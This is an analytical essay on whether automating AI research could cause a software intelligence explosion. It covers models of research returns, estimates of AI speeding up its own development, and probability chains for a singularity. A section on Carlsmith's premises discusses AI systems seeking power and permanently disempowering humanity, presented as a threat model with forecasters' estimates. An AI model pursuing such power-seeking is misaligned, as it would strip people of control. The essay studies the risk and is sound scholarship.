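Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines difficulty and effort in a toy model. The number of computers is fixed, and at first they can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

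Suppose the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, each longer than the last. Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers, and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the model reaches infinity. Research gets harder in both cases. The boundary between the two outcomes is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has also doubled.

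The general version needs two quantities. Let *A* be the level of the software, measured by how much research the fixed stock of computers can do, and let *R* be all the research effort so far. Both start at 1. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles when *R* doubles, so

A = Rʳ

While people do the research, *R* grows as fast as companies can hire, and *A* keeps rising whatever the value of *r*. The threshold appears when AI does all the work. The effort added in each unit of time is then proportional to *A*, and with a suitable unit of time

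dR/dt = A = Rʳ

To double *A* again, the researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/r), but they now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster when *r* is above 1. In the next table, the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Software level after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13 |
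| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46 |
| 1 | the same | 4,096 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | infinite after 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | infinite after 2.7 months |

As with Solomonoff's equations, an infinite value means that the model has broken down. Forethought accepts that *r* must fall to zero as software nears the best that a given set of computers can run. An explosion that lasted only two doublings would leave software a little over four times as good, which is too small a gain to call a singularity.

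Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. With *r* at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which Forethought thinks is perhaps comparable to a year of recent progress from all sources, including more and better chips. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research, but how far software improves also depends on the starting speed and the distance to the limit.

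Self-improvement could be fast at first. The computers used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions. But the first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If they needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

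### Measuring the returns

Fermi could calculate the key number for his pile before he withdrew the rod. The corresponding number here is *r*, which relates progress to research effort, whether humans or AI do the research. In principle, researchers can therefore measure it before AI takes over the research. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common method of dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles every six months while effort doubles every year, *r* is 2.

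Efficiency here usually means how little computing power a new method needs to match an old result. The research group Epoch AI estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months. Effort is harder to measure, and Epoch used the number of researchers in a field. Forethought quotes these estimates of *r* from Epoch's work:

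| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above the threshold. But Forethought regards computer vision as the field most relevant to leading AI, and the estimate for vision ranges from a clear fizzle to a strong explosion. That estimate also measures the computing needed to train a model, whereas the self-improvement loop depends on how many automated researchers the computers can run once the model is trained.

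Forethought then adjusts the figures by judgement. It raises them perhaps by a factor of two because improvements made after the main training multiply the earlier gains, and by up to another factor of two because new abilities matter as well as lower costs. That gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which falls to about 0.5 to 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of computers.

These adjustments are reasonable, but each is larger than the gap between the vision estimate and the threshold. The final range includes both a thirteenfold gain in a year and a modelled gain that becomes infinite in under four months. Forethought calls an explosion "decently likely" under its assumptions and says that nobody can be confident either way, which is about as strong a conclusion as the data support.

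Another paper with similar numbers would add less support than it seems to. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the loop in more detail, with the initial speed-up and the returns to research among its main parameters. But the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum acknowledges that it and the earlier report both draw heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, so errors in those estimates would make both wrong. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, which it attributes to weak data and badly specified models.

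### Whether ideas are enough without more computers

Researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes computing power. The AI estimates of *r* use data from years when computing power was growing fast. If that growth produced part of the progress, the estimates overstate how much progress researchers would make once the supply of chips stopped growing. Forethought halves its range for this reason.

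One reply is that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from trial runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a large supply of automated researchers could catch design errors before a run starts, or stop it as soon as the result is clear. However, people may have found many of the best algorithms by being the first to work at each new scale. If so, researchers working at a fixed scale would soon run out of easy discoveries.

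Davidson also notes that some methods help much more in large models than in small ones, so growth in computing makes them look better than they would be in an intelligence explosion with fixed hardware. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, though, the old methods would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the new ones, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

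Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows less over such a short time. He may be right, but a small distortion matters close to a threshold. Growth rates are compared using logarithms, so the correction in his example would lower *r* by about a quarter, from 1.4 to just under 1.1. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would show the size of the effect.

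Training time is another possible obstacle. The largest models take months to train, which limits how quickly each round of self-improvement can finish. Forethought answers that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it better. Training time would then delay self-improvement rather than prevent it. However, shortening training this way leaves less of each gain for improving the model, and Forethought concedes that this trade-off might stop self-improvement from accelerating.

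### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than Forethought's, the hypothesis that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He is willing to assume that general intelligence is a sensible notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence will grow in this way.

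Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved medicines in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad adds that machines can't escape this by being better researchers, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

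This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that each improvement will be as easy as the last. But the research model already includes rising difficulty, and in that model the chip figures support the opposite conclusion. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity, an *r* of about 5. Forethought quotes a similar figure for the graphics chips used in AI. The *r* in Thorstad's own example of ideas getting harder to find is therefore far above the threshold. Software may well be different, and a loop that ran through chips would have to wait for factories. Still, a critic has to show that research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows, not merely that it gets harder.

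Thorstad uses the same figures against Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, and he supports this by supposing that AI's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, but he goes too far in concluding that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising. The effort per *doubling* rose, but a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

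Thorstad can keep that conclusion only if intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, and he argues for this separately. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. Thorstad notes that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years.

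Few people would accept that figure, but whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is one, although it has the faults already described. The relevant scale for the feedback loop is how much AI research a system can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

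He also argues from bottlenecks. If a fraction *p* of some work goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If only nine-tenths of research work can be accelerated, research as a whole can never become more than ten times faster, however much that portion speeds up. This is a serious obstacle to explosive growth, which requires every slow part of research to speed up eventually. But research at ten times its former speed would still complete a decade's work in a year, which may be enough to transform human affairs.

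Physical limits are less disputed. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Forethought agrees that limits exist but expects them to be well above the level of the first automated researchers. Humans are the first species on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to think we are the best possible. The first automated researchers will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. We can therefore expect room for improvement, but we can't infer from this whether software could improve tenfold or a millionfold.

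Thorstad's remaining objection is that such unusual growth is improbable at the outset, so it needs strong evidence. This is a fair demand, and the present estimates of *r* don't meet it. But his reasons don't support his further claim that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial". By his own account, they place the burden of proof on its defenders, and a failure to meet that burden wouldn't show that the hypothesis is false.

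### How far AI already speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR measured progress with an index that Anthropic builds from many benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

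Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

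The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from informal polls at Anthropic, where staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Still, the two figures need not conflict. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up would be 1.85 times, according to the formula for bottlenecks. Nobody has measured the true share, so this example shows only that a large personal gain can become a modest gain for the company.

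*My picture of the present in AI* makes the same reduction with lower estimates. It puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 or 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. The overall figure is smaller because engineering is only one part of the labour, new algorithms also need computing power for experiments, and AI progress comes partly from larger training runs and more data.

Even the cause of Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that frontier models' scores on its capabilities index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Nobody credited AI assistants for that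 jump, because they were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same kind of training was the cause.

The objection is strong, and METR partly accepts it, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. The two explanations lead to different predictions. Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, constant pace if the new training method caused a single jump, but the pace should rise again if AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who has seen the evidence the company redacted, wrote that AI is speeding up its research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

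A doubled pace also doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. In the research model, the growth rate of software is *r* times the ratio of current effort to all past effort, so a sudden doubling of effort doubles the growth rate whether *r* is 0.5 or 3. The difference appears only later, depending on whether the extra progress produces enough new effort to keep the growth rate rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

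### Algorithms, computing power and Kaplan's figures

In early December 2026 Anthropic released data that bear on the software side of the loop. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

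This supports one premise of a software explosion, that models can improve a great deal without ever larger training runs. McCandlish drew the same conclusion. He expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, though he still regards computing power as an important basis of research. The figure of 10²⁶ covers the training of a finished model, not the experiments that came before it. A company could train a fairly small model with methods it found through an enormous number of trial runs, so Kaplan's disclosure does not settle the dispute about experiments.

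His data also show how much an estimate of progress depends on the measure. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, because later training had improved them. METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, by contrast, had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, while measures of its models' abilities showed no comparable acceleration. Researchers don't agree on why. For OpenAI, calculating *r* from the loss would give a much higher value than calculating it from the models' abilities, even with the same count of researchers.

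Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. These figures would help measure research effort, the denominator of the fraction, which outsiders have so far had to guess from the number of researchers.

### A mechanism or only its name

In the research model, if AI does all the research on AI software and *r* stays above 1 without more computers, software will improve faster and faster until *r* falls below 1. This conditional claim follows from the model's arithmetic, so we can be nearly certain of it within the model. The model does not establish whether AI will take over all the research, what *r* will be by then, or how long it will stay high. Those questions require evidence about the world, and current estimates of *r* range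 from below 1 to above 1.

Many people who argue for a singularity name a mechanism without describing how it would work, so their arguments don't reach even a conditional claim. Thorstad finds two examples in Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests that one clever programming insight might produce superintelligence in a single step, or that a machine might pass some level of general reasoning and then apply that reasoning to itself. Both are possible, but Bostrom gives no reason to think either is likely, so they add little to the original hope that machines will improve themselves quickly.

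A reader can test whether an argument describes a mechanism or only names one by removing the label "recursive self-improvement". The speaker should still be able to say what improves, what it improves in turn, by how much and how long that takes. They should also be able to say what else the process needs, such as computing power, and what observation would show it slowing down.

If AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, someone who says this is the start of an intelligence explosion still has to show that it will lead to further doublings, each at least as quick as the last.

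Sceptics also use labels this way when they say "diminishing returns" or "bottlenecks" will stop the process. Returns to chip research diminished for more than forty years while chips became millions of times better. A sceptic who relies on diminishing returns should therefore say how steeply the returns diminish, and why *r* will be below 1 by the time machines do the research.

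## Putting probabilities on a chain of steps

A singularity of Good's kind needs several uncertain things to happen one after another. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (January 2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to find the range of probabilities that a reasonable person could assign to the whole sequence. Some intelligent people had told him with complete certainty that the singularity was nonsense, and others were just as certain that it should be one of humanity's main concerns.

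### Nielsen's three steps

Nielsen took three steps from Vinge's 1993 essay:

- *A*: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- *B*: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed people.
- *C*: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

In this story *C* can't happen without *B*, and *B* can't happen without *A*, so

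P(C) = P(C | B) · P(B | A) · P(A)

Nielsen then limited P(A) to between 0.1 and 0.9. In his view, anyone who puts it as low as 0.01 is claiming a deep insight into human thought that nobody yet has. Anyone who puts it at 0.99 is assuming that there is no hidden obstacle and ignoring a chance of at least a few per cent that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century. He gave *B* the same limits because nobody knew enough to rule out either self-improvement or a bottleneck. For *C* he raised the lower limit to 0.2. Some sceptics he had met thought that superintelligent machines would take no interest in people, or that a shortage of theoretical discoveries is not what holds civilisation back. He found neither idea compelling but allowed for both.

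| Position | *A* | *B* given *A* | *C* given *B* | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range, low end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Wide range, high end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Moderate range, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate range, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |

A person reaches 0.2 per cent only by being as sceptical as Nielsen allows about all three steps. He aimed the result mainly at people who laugh at the idea, since a one in 500 chance of the end of the human era is still worth taking seriously. But it counts equally against people who call the singularity inevitable, because even the most confident estimate he considers reasonable leaves a 27 per cent chance of no singularity within a century.

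Several readers objected to using numbers at all. One thought an honest range might run from 0.0001 to 99 per cent. Nielsen answered that someone who says "it's all nonsense" is already asserting a very low probability, and that he was only asking whether they could justify it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophes, but also recommends other ways of describing uncertainty.

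### The first step in 2026

Public AI models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a probability of 0.1 for human-level AI by 2111 is hard to defend. The next table replaces the range for *A* and keeps Nielsen's other figures. The new inputs are illustrative, and their upper limit of 0.97 allows for the possibility of the major setback Nielsen mentions.

| Range for *A* | Wide result | Moderate result |
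|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's, 2011 (wide 0.1–0.9, moderate 0.2–0.8) | 0.2%–73% | 1.2%–51% |
| Illustrative, 2026 (wide 0.8–0.97, moderate 0.9–0.95) | 1.6%–79% | 5.4%–61% |
| *A* is certain | 2%–81% | 6%–64% |

The low end of the wide range rises eightfold, while the high end hardly moves. Progress towards human-level AI is therefore strong evidence against dismissing the singularity, but it does little to support certainty. Even if human-level machines arrived tomorrow, Nielsen's enthusiast could go no higher than 81 per cent without new evidence about self-improvement and its effects. Some of the evidence for *A* also bears on *B*. If AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, for instance, a person should reconsider both figures.

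### How the number of steps changes the answer

An anonymous commenter noticed that Nielsen's answer depends on how many steps one divides the story into. The commenter added a step between *B* and *C*, in which the new machines care about the physical world and don't retreat into virtual ones. If each of the two resulting steps gets a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, the range for *C* given *B* drops to between 0.04 and 0.81, although nobody has learned anything new.

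Nielsen replied that dividing the step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to the probability of the whole. If *C* given *B* was 0.5 before, the halves could be about 0.71 each, but not 0.5 each. His mathematics is right, but the commenter was saying that people who have to judge something nobody understands choose a number near the middle, however small the step is. The following table shows what happens if they do this every time.

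| Number of steps | Each at 0.1 | Each at 0.5 | Each at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 6 | one in a million | 1.6% | 53% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 0.1% | 35% |

The commenter then wrote a chain of nine steps, in which copyright restrictions might stop a machine from rewriting itself or its owners might switch it off too soon. Nielsen multiplied the probabilities in part of this chain. Together they implied that somebody would design a working AI of human intelligence but that, with 99 per cent probability, nobody would get it running. He didn't think any reasonable person could believe that, so he concluded that some of the numbers had to be wrong.

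Nielsen's own chain has a milder form of the same fault. His low values for *B* and *C* multiply to 0.02, so his most extreme sceptic is 98 per cent sure that human-level machines would not lead to a singularity. If he had treated *B* and *C* as one step and applied his usual lower limit of 0.1, the wide range would have started at 1 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. Part of the difference between "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" therefore comes from how he divided the chain into steps.

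### Judging later steps as if earlier ones had happened

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain can also give the wrong total if each step is judged only on what is known today, without assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of ten heads in a row is one half, not one in 1,024, because if the first toss lands heads, the rest must too. Success in the early stages of a technology can similarly make later success more likely, though to a lesser degree, since whatever made the early stages possible may also help with the later ones.

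Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders knew about this problem when they wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities, starting with 60 per cent for inventing the algorithms and ending with 95 per cent for avoiding a severe depression, and got 0.4 per cent. They admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they adjusted each probability for the conditions that step assumes. For example, in a world close to general AI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war.

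Some of their later steps still seem to assume present conditions. They give war a 30 per cent chance of derailing AI, partly because an invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. But an earlier step assumes that companies have expanded chip production enormously, and those companies would probably have built many of the new factories outside Taiwan.

Correcting this would not change their conclusion much. They give a 38 per cent chance of avoiding all five possible derailments (regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depression). If we ignore all five, the total rises only to 1.1 per cent. Their most pessimistic factor is a 16 per cent chance that AI able to replace a human worker will cost less than $25 an hour to run. If we also raise this to 90 per cent, the total becomes 6 per cent. Rejecting their answer therefore requires disputing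 several of the technical steps, not only the derailments. One of these steps is inventing cheap and capable robots, which their definition of AGI requires but many singularity claims do not.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this family of errors the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description of three mistakes. People multiply probabilities without assuming that the earlier stages succeeded, or they assume this but don't revise their beliefs enough. They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can make anything look improbable by listing more stages.

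Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who described six "stages of doom" on Donald Trump's way to the Republican nomination. Trump went on to win it. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the last stages using his original opinion of Trump. He should have used the opinion he would have formed after watching Trump win for months.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen after death would be revived. Kaufman replied that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one main route to revival. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded that his first version had so many kinds of "other" failure that they added up to 75 per cent, and that it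 is hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened.

Kaufman thinks explicit chains are still a good method because they make people consider each thing that could go wrong. Businesses use them to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and he says they do much better this way than by guessing the final figure. But a business can measure how many visitors take each step, and nobody has similar data on how often human-level machines lead to a singularity. His example shows that the multiplication works when the inputs are good, but not that people's guesses about AI are good inputs.

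### Several routes to the same outcome

If an outcome can come about in more than one way, the probabilities of the routes have to be added and the overlap subtracted:

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Suppose a person gives each a 30 per cent chance of success by some date. These chances can't simply be added, because the total would be 120 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But if all four need the same thing, such as much cheaper computing, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as low as 30 per cent.

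Muehlhauser (2012) compares an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, since both can happen by several routes, and says that people tend to underestimate such outcomes. People can also overestimate them, because slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes and then adding them up gives a total that is far too high, as the forum writer TFD points out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. TFD finds that people rarely do the sum. They usually just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it has many routes, and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

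### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented chain in this field concerns catastrophe rather than the singularity itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he wrote the report for, then asked other people to review it and give their own figures. The table compares his figures with those of three reviewers: Kokotajlo, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Thorstad. The last column gives the median answers, as of May 2023, of a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions).

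| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and surpasses the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
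| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| The loss is a catastrophe for humanity's future | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | 5% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of about three million, but they almost agree on the first step. Most of their disagreement comes from the third and fifth steps, so discussing when advanced AI will arrive would do little to resolve it. Showing where people disagree is a good reason to write out a chain, even if nobody trusts the final probability.

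Thorstad has since explained his doubts at more length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that the case depends on a strong form of the thesis that agents with many different goals would all tend to seek power, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes that strong form. If he is right, people should be less confident of the third step. But, as with his objections to the intelligence explosion, the lack of a good argument for the step doesn't justify a probability as low as one in a thousand.

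The last two rows of the table also differ for some people. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent, and he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall figure. Part of that gap may come from using medians, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

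Carlsmith warned readers not to take his total too seriously. It moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and low and high inputs gave results from 1 to 40 per cent. By May 2022, thirteen months after he finished the report, he had raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates uses a range for each step instead of a single number. His average is about 1.6 per cent, but he considers averages misleading when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Ranges show the uncertainty, but they don't correct for a missing route or a step judged on wrong assumptions.

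Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's figure was far too low and blamed the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observes that people who try to look reasonably unsure about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's own three-step version also came to 5 per cent, but he had deliberately made the two results agree, so it was not an independent check. When Soares tested himself, he got 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

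Soares also applied the method to the opposite outcome, human survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are careful and competent. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent gets a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. These were not Soares's own estimates. He used them to show that whichever outcome is treated as needing several conditions will look unlikely. Carlsmith correctly replied that survival may not need all three. He added that a good chain should include only the steps the outcome requires. A low product is correct when an outcome does require several separate events, such as somebody winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

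### What 99 per cent requires

Suppose someone lists five steps to a singularity by 2040 and is 99 per cent sure of the conclusion. If the steps are equally probable, each must have a probability of 0.99 to the power of one-fifth, which is about 99.8 per cent.

| Probability of each of five steps | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

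At 99.8 per cent confidence, a person can be wrong about only one such step in 500. Nielsen mentions a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100 per cent certain they could spell a word spelled it correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

Even if the steps are so strongly linked that the first makes the others almost certain, a singularity cannot be more probable than any step it requires. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a singularity must therefore be at least 99 per cent sure of every necessary step. This test does not multiply probabilities, so it does not commit the multiple-stage fallacy. If one necessary step is that *r*, the returns to software research, will be above 1 when AI takes over the work, Forethought's range of about 0.5 to 2 rules out that much confidence. The believer would need much better evidence about *r* or an argument that a singularity could happen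 even if *r* were not above 1.

### Checking a chain

Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.9 to *A*, 0.5 to *B* given *A*, and 0.6 to *C* given *B*. The product is 0.27. She can check that figure in three ways before trusting it.

The easiest method is to merge some steps. She estimates, without thinking about *B*, that a transformation would have a probability of 0.5 if human-level machines existed, but her chain implied only 0.3.

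To find out why, she divides the story differently, according to whether the machines become much more intelligent than people. One of Nielsen's commenters had pointed out that much of the impact would follow simply from having intelligent beings that are software, because people could copy them without educating each one and run them faster. She gives a transformation by this second route a probability of 0.4. The two routes can't both occur, so there is no overlap to subtract:

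0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45

Her first chain left out a route that would add 18 percentage points to the total. Whether it belongs there depends on her definition of a singularity, since people disagree about whether a world full of fast human-level machines would be one.

Finally, she estimates the conclusion directly, preferably before doing any sums, and gets 60 per cent. She shouldn't just average this with the 45 per cent, because she may be able to find the cause of the gap. She may have been thinking of a singularity at any time, while Nielsen's first step has a deadline. She may have overlooked another route, or judged a later step by today's standards. Or the direct estimate may be the faulty one. Carlsmith noticed that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it, and talking to such people can raise a person's estimate without giving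 her any new evidence.

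## Weighing a single persuasive argument

A reader may find one argument for a singularity completely convincing, even after looking for a mistake in it. How far this should change her mind depends on how often people meet equally convincing arguments for false claims.

### Turning an argument into odds

Suppose that 90 per cent of true claims about the far future attract an argument that an intelligent reader can't refute, and that 30 per cent of false claims do too. These figures are only illustrative. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, so here it is 90/30, or 3. By Bayes' rule,

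odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the reader gave a singularity a credence of 10 per cent, her odds were 1 to 9. The argument makes them 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a credence of 25 per cent. She should take the claim more seriously but still think it is probably false.

The next table keeps the 90 per cent for true claims and changes the figure for false ones.

| False claims that attract such an argument | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
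|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 3% | 30 | 77% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99.9% |

Most prose arguments about the future probably belong near the top of the table. People mainly see the arguments that others found convincing enough to pass on. Enthusiastic supporters of a claim also make many attempts to argue for it, and the best ones survive. Some vague arguments go unrefuted because a critic would first have to work out what they mean. Chalmers did this for Good's paragraph, but people who think a claim is nonsense rarely bother.

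The same reasoning applies to someone who searches for a good argument and finds none. With the original figures, 10 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones lack such an argument, so her credence should fall from 10 per cent to under 2 per cent. Anyone who counts the good arguments but ignores the failed searches will end up too confident that the claim is true.

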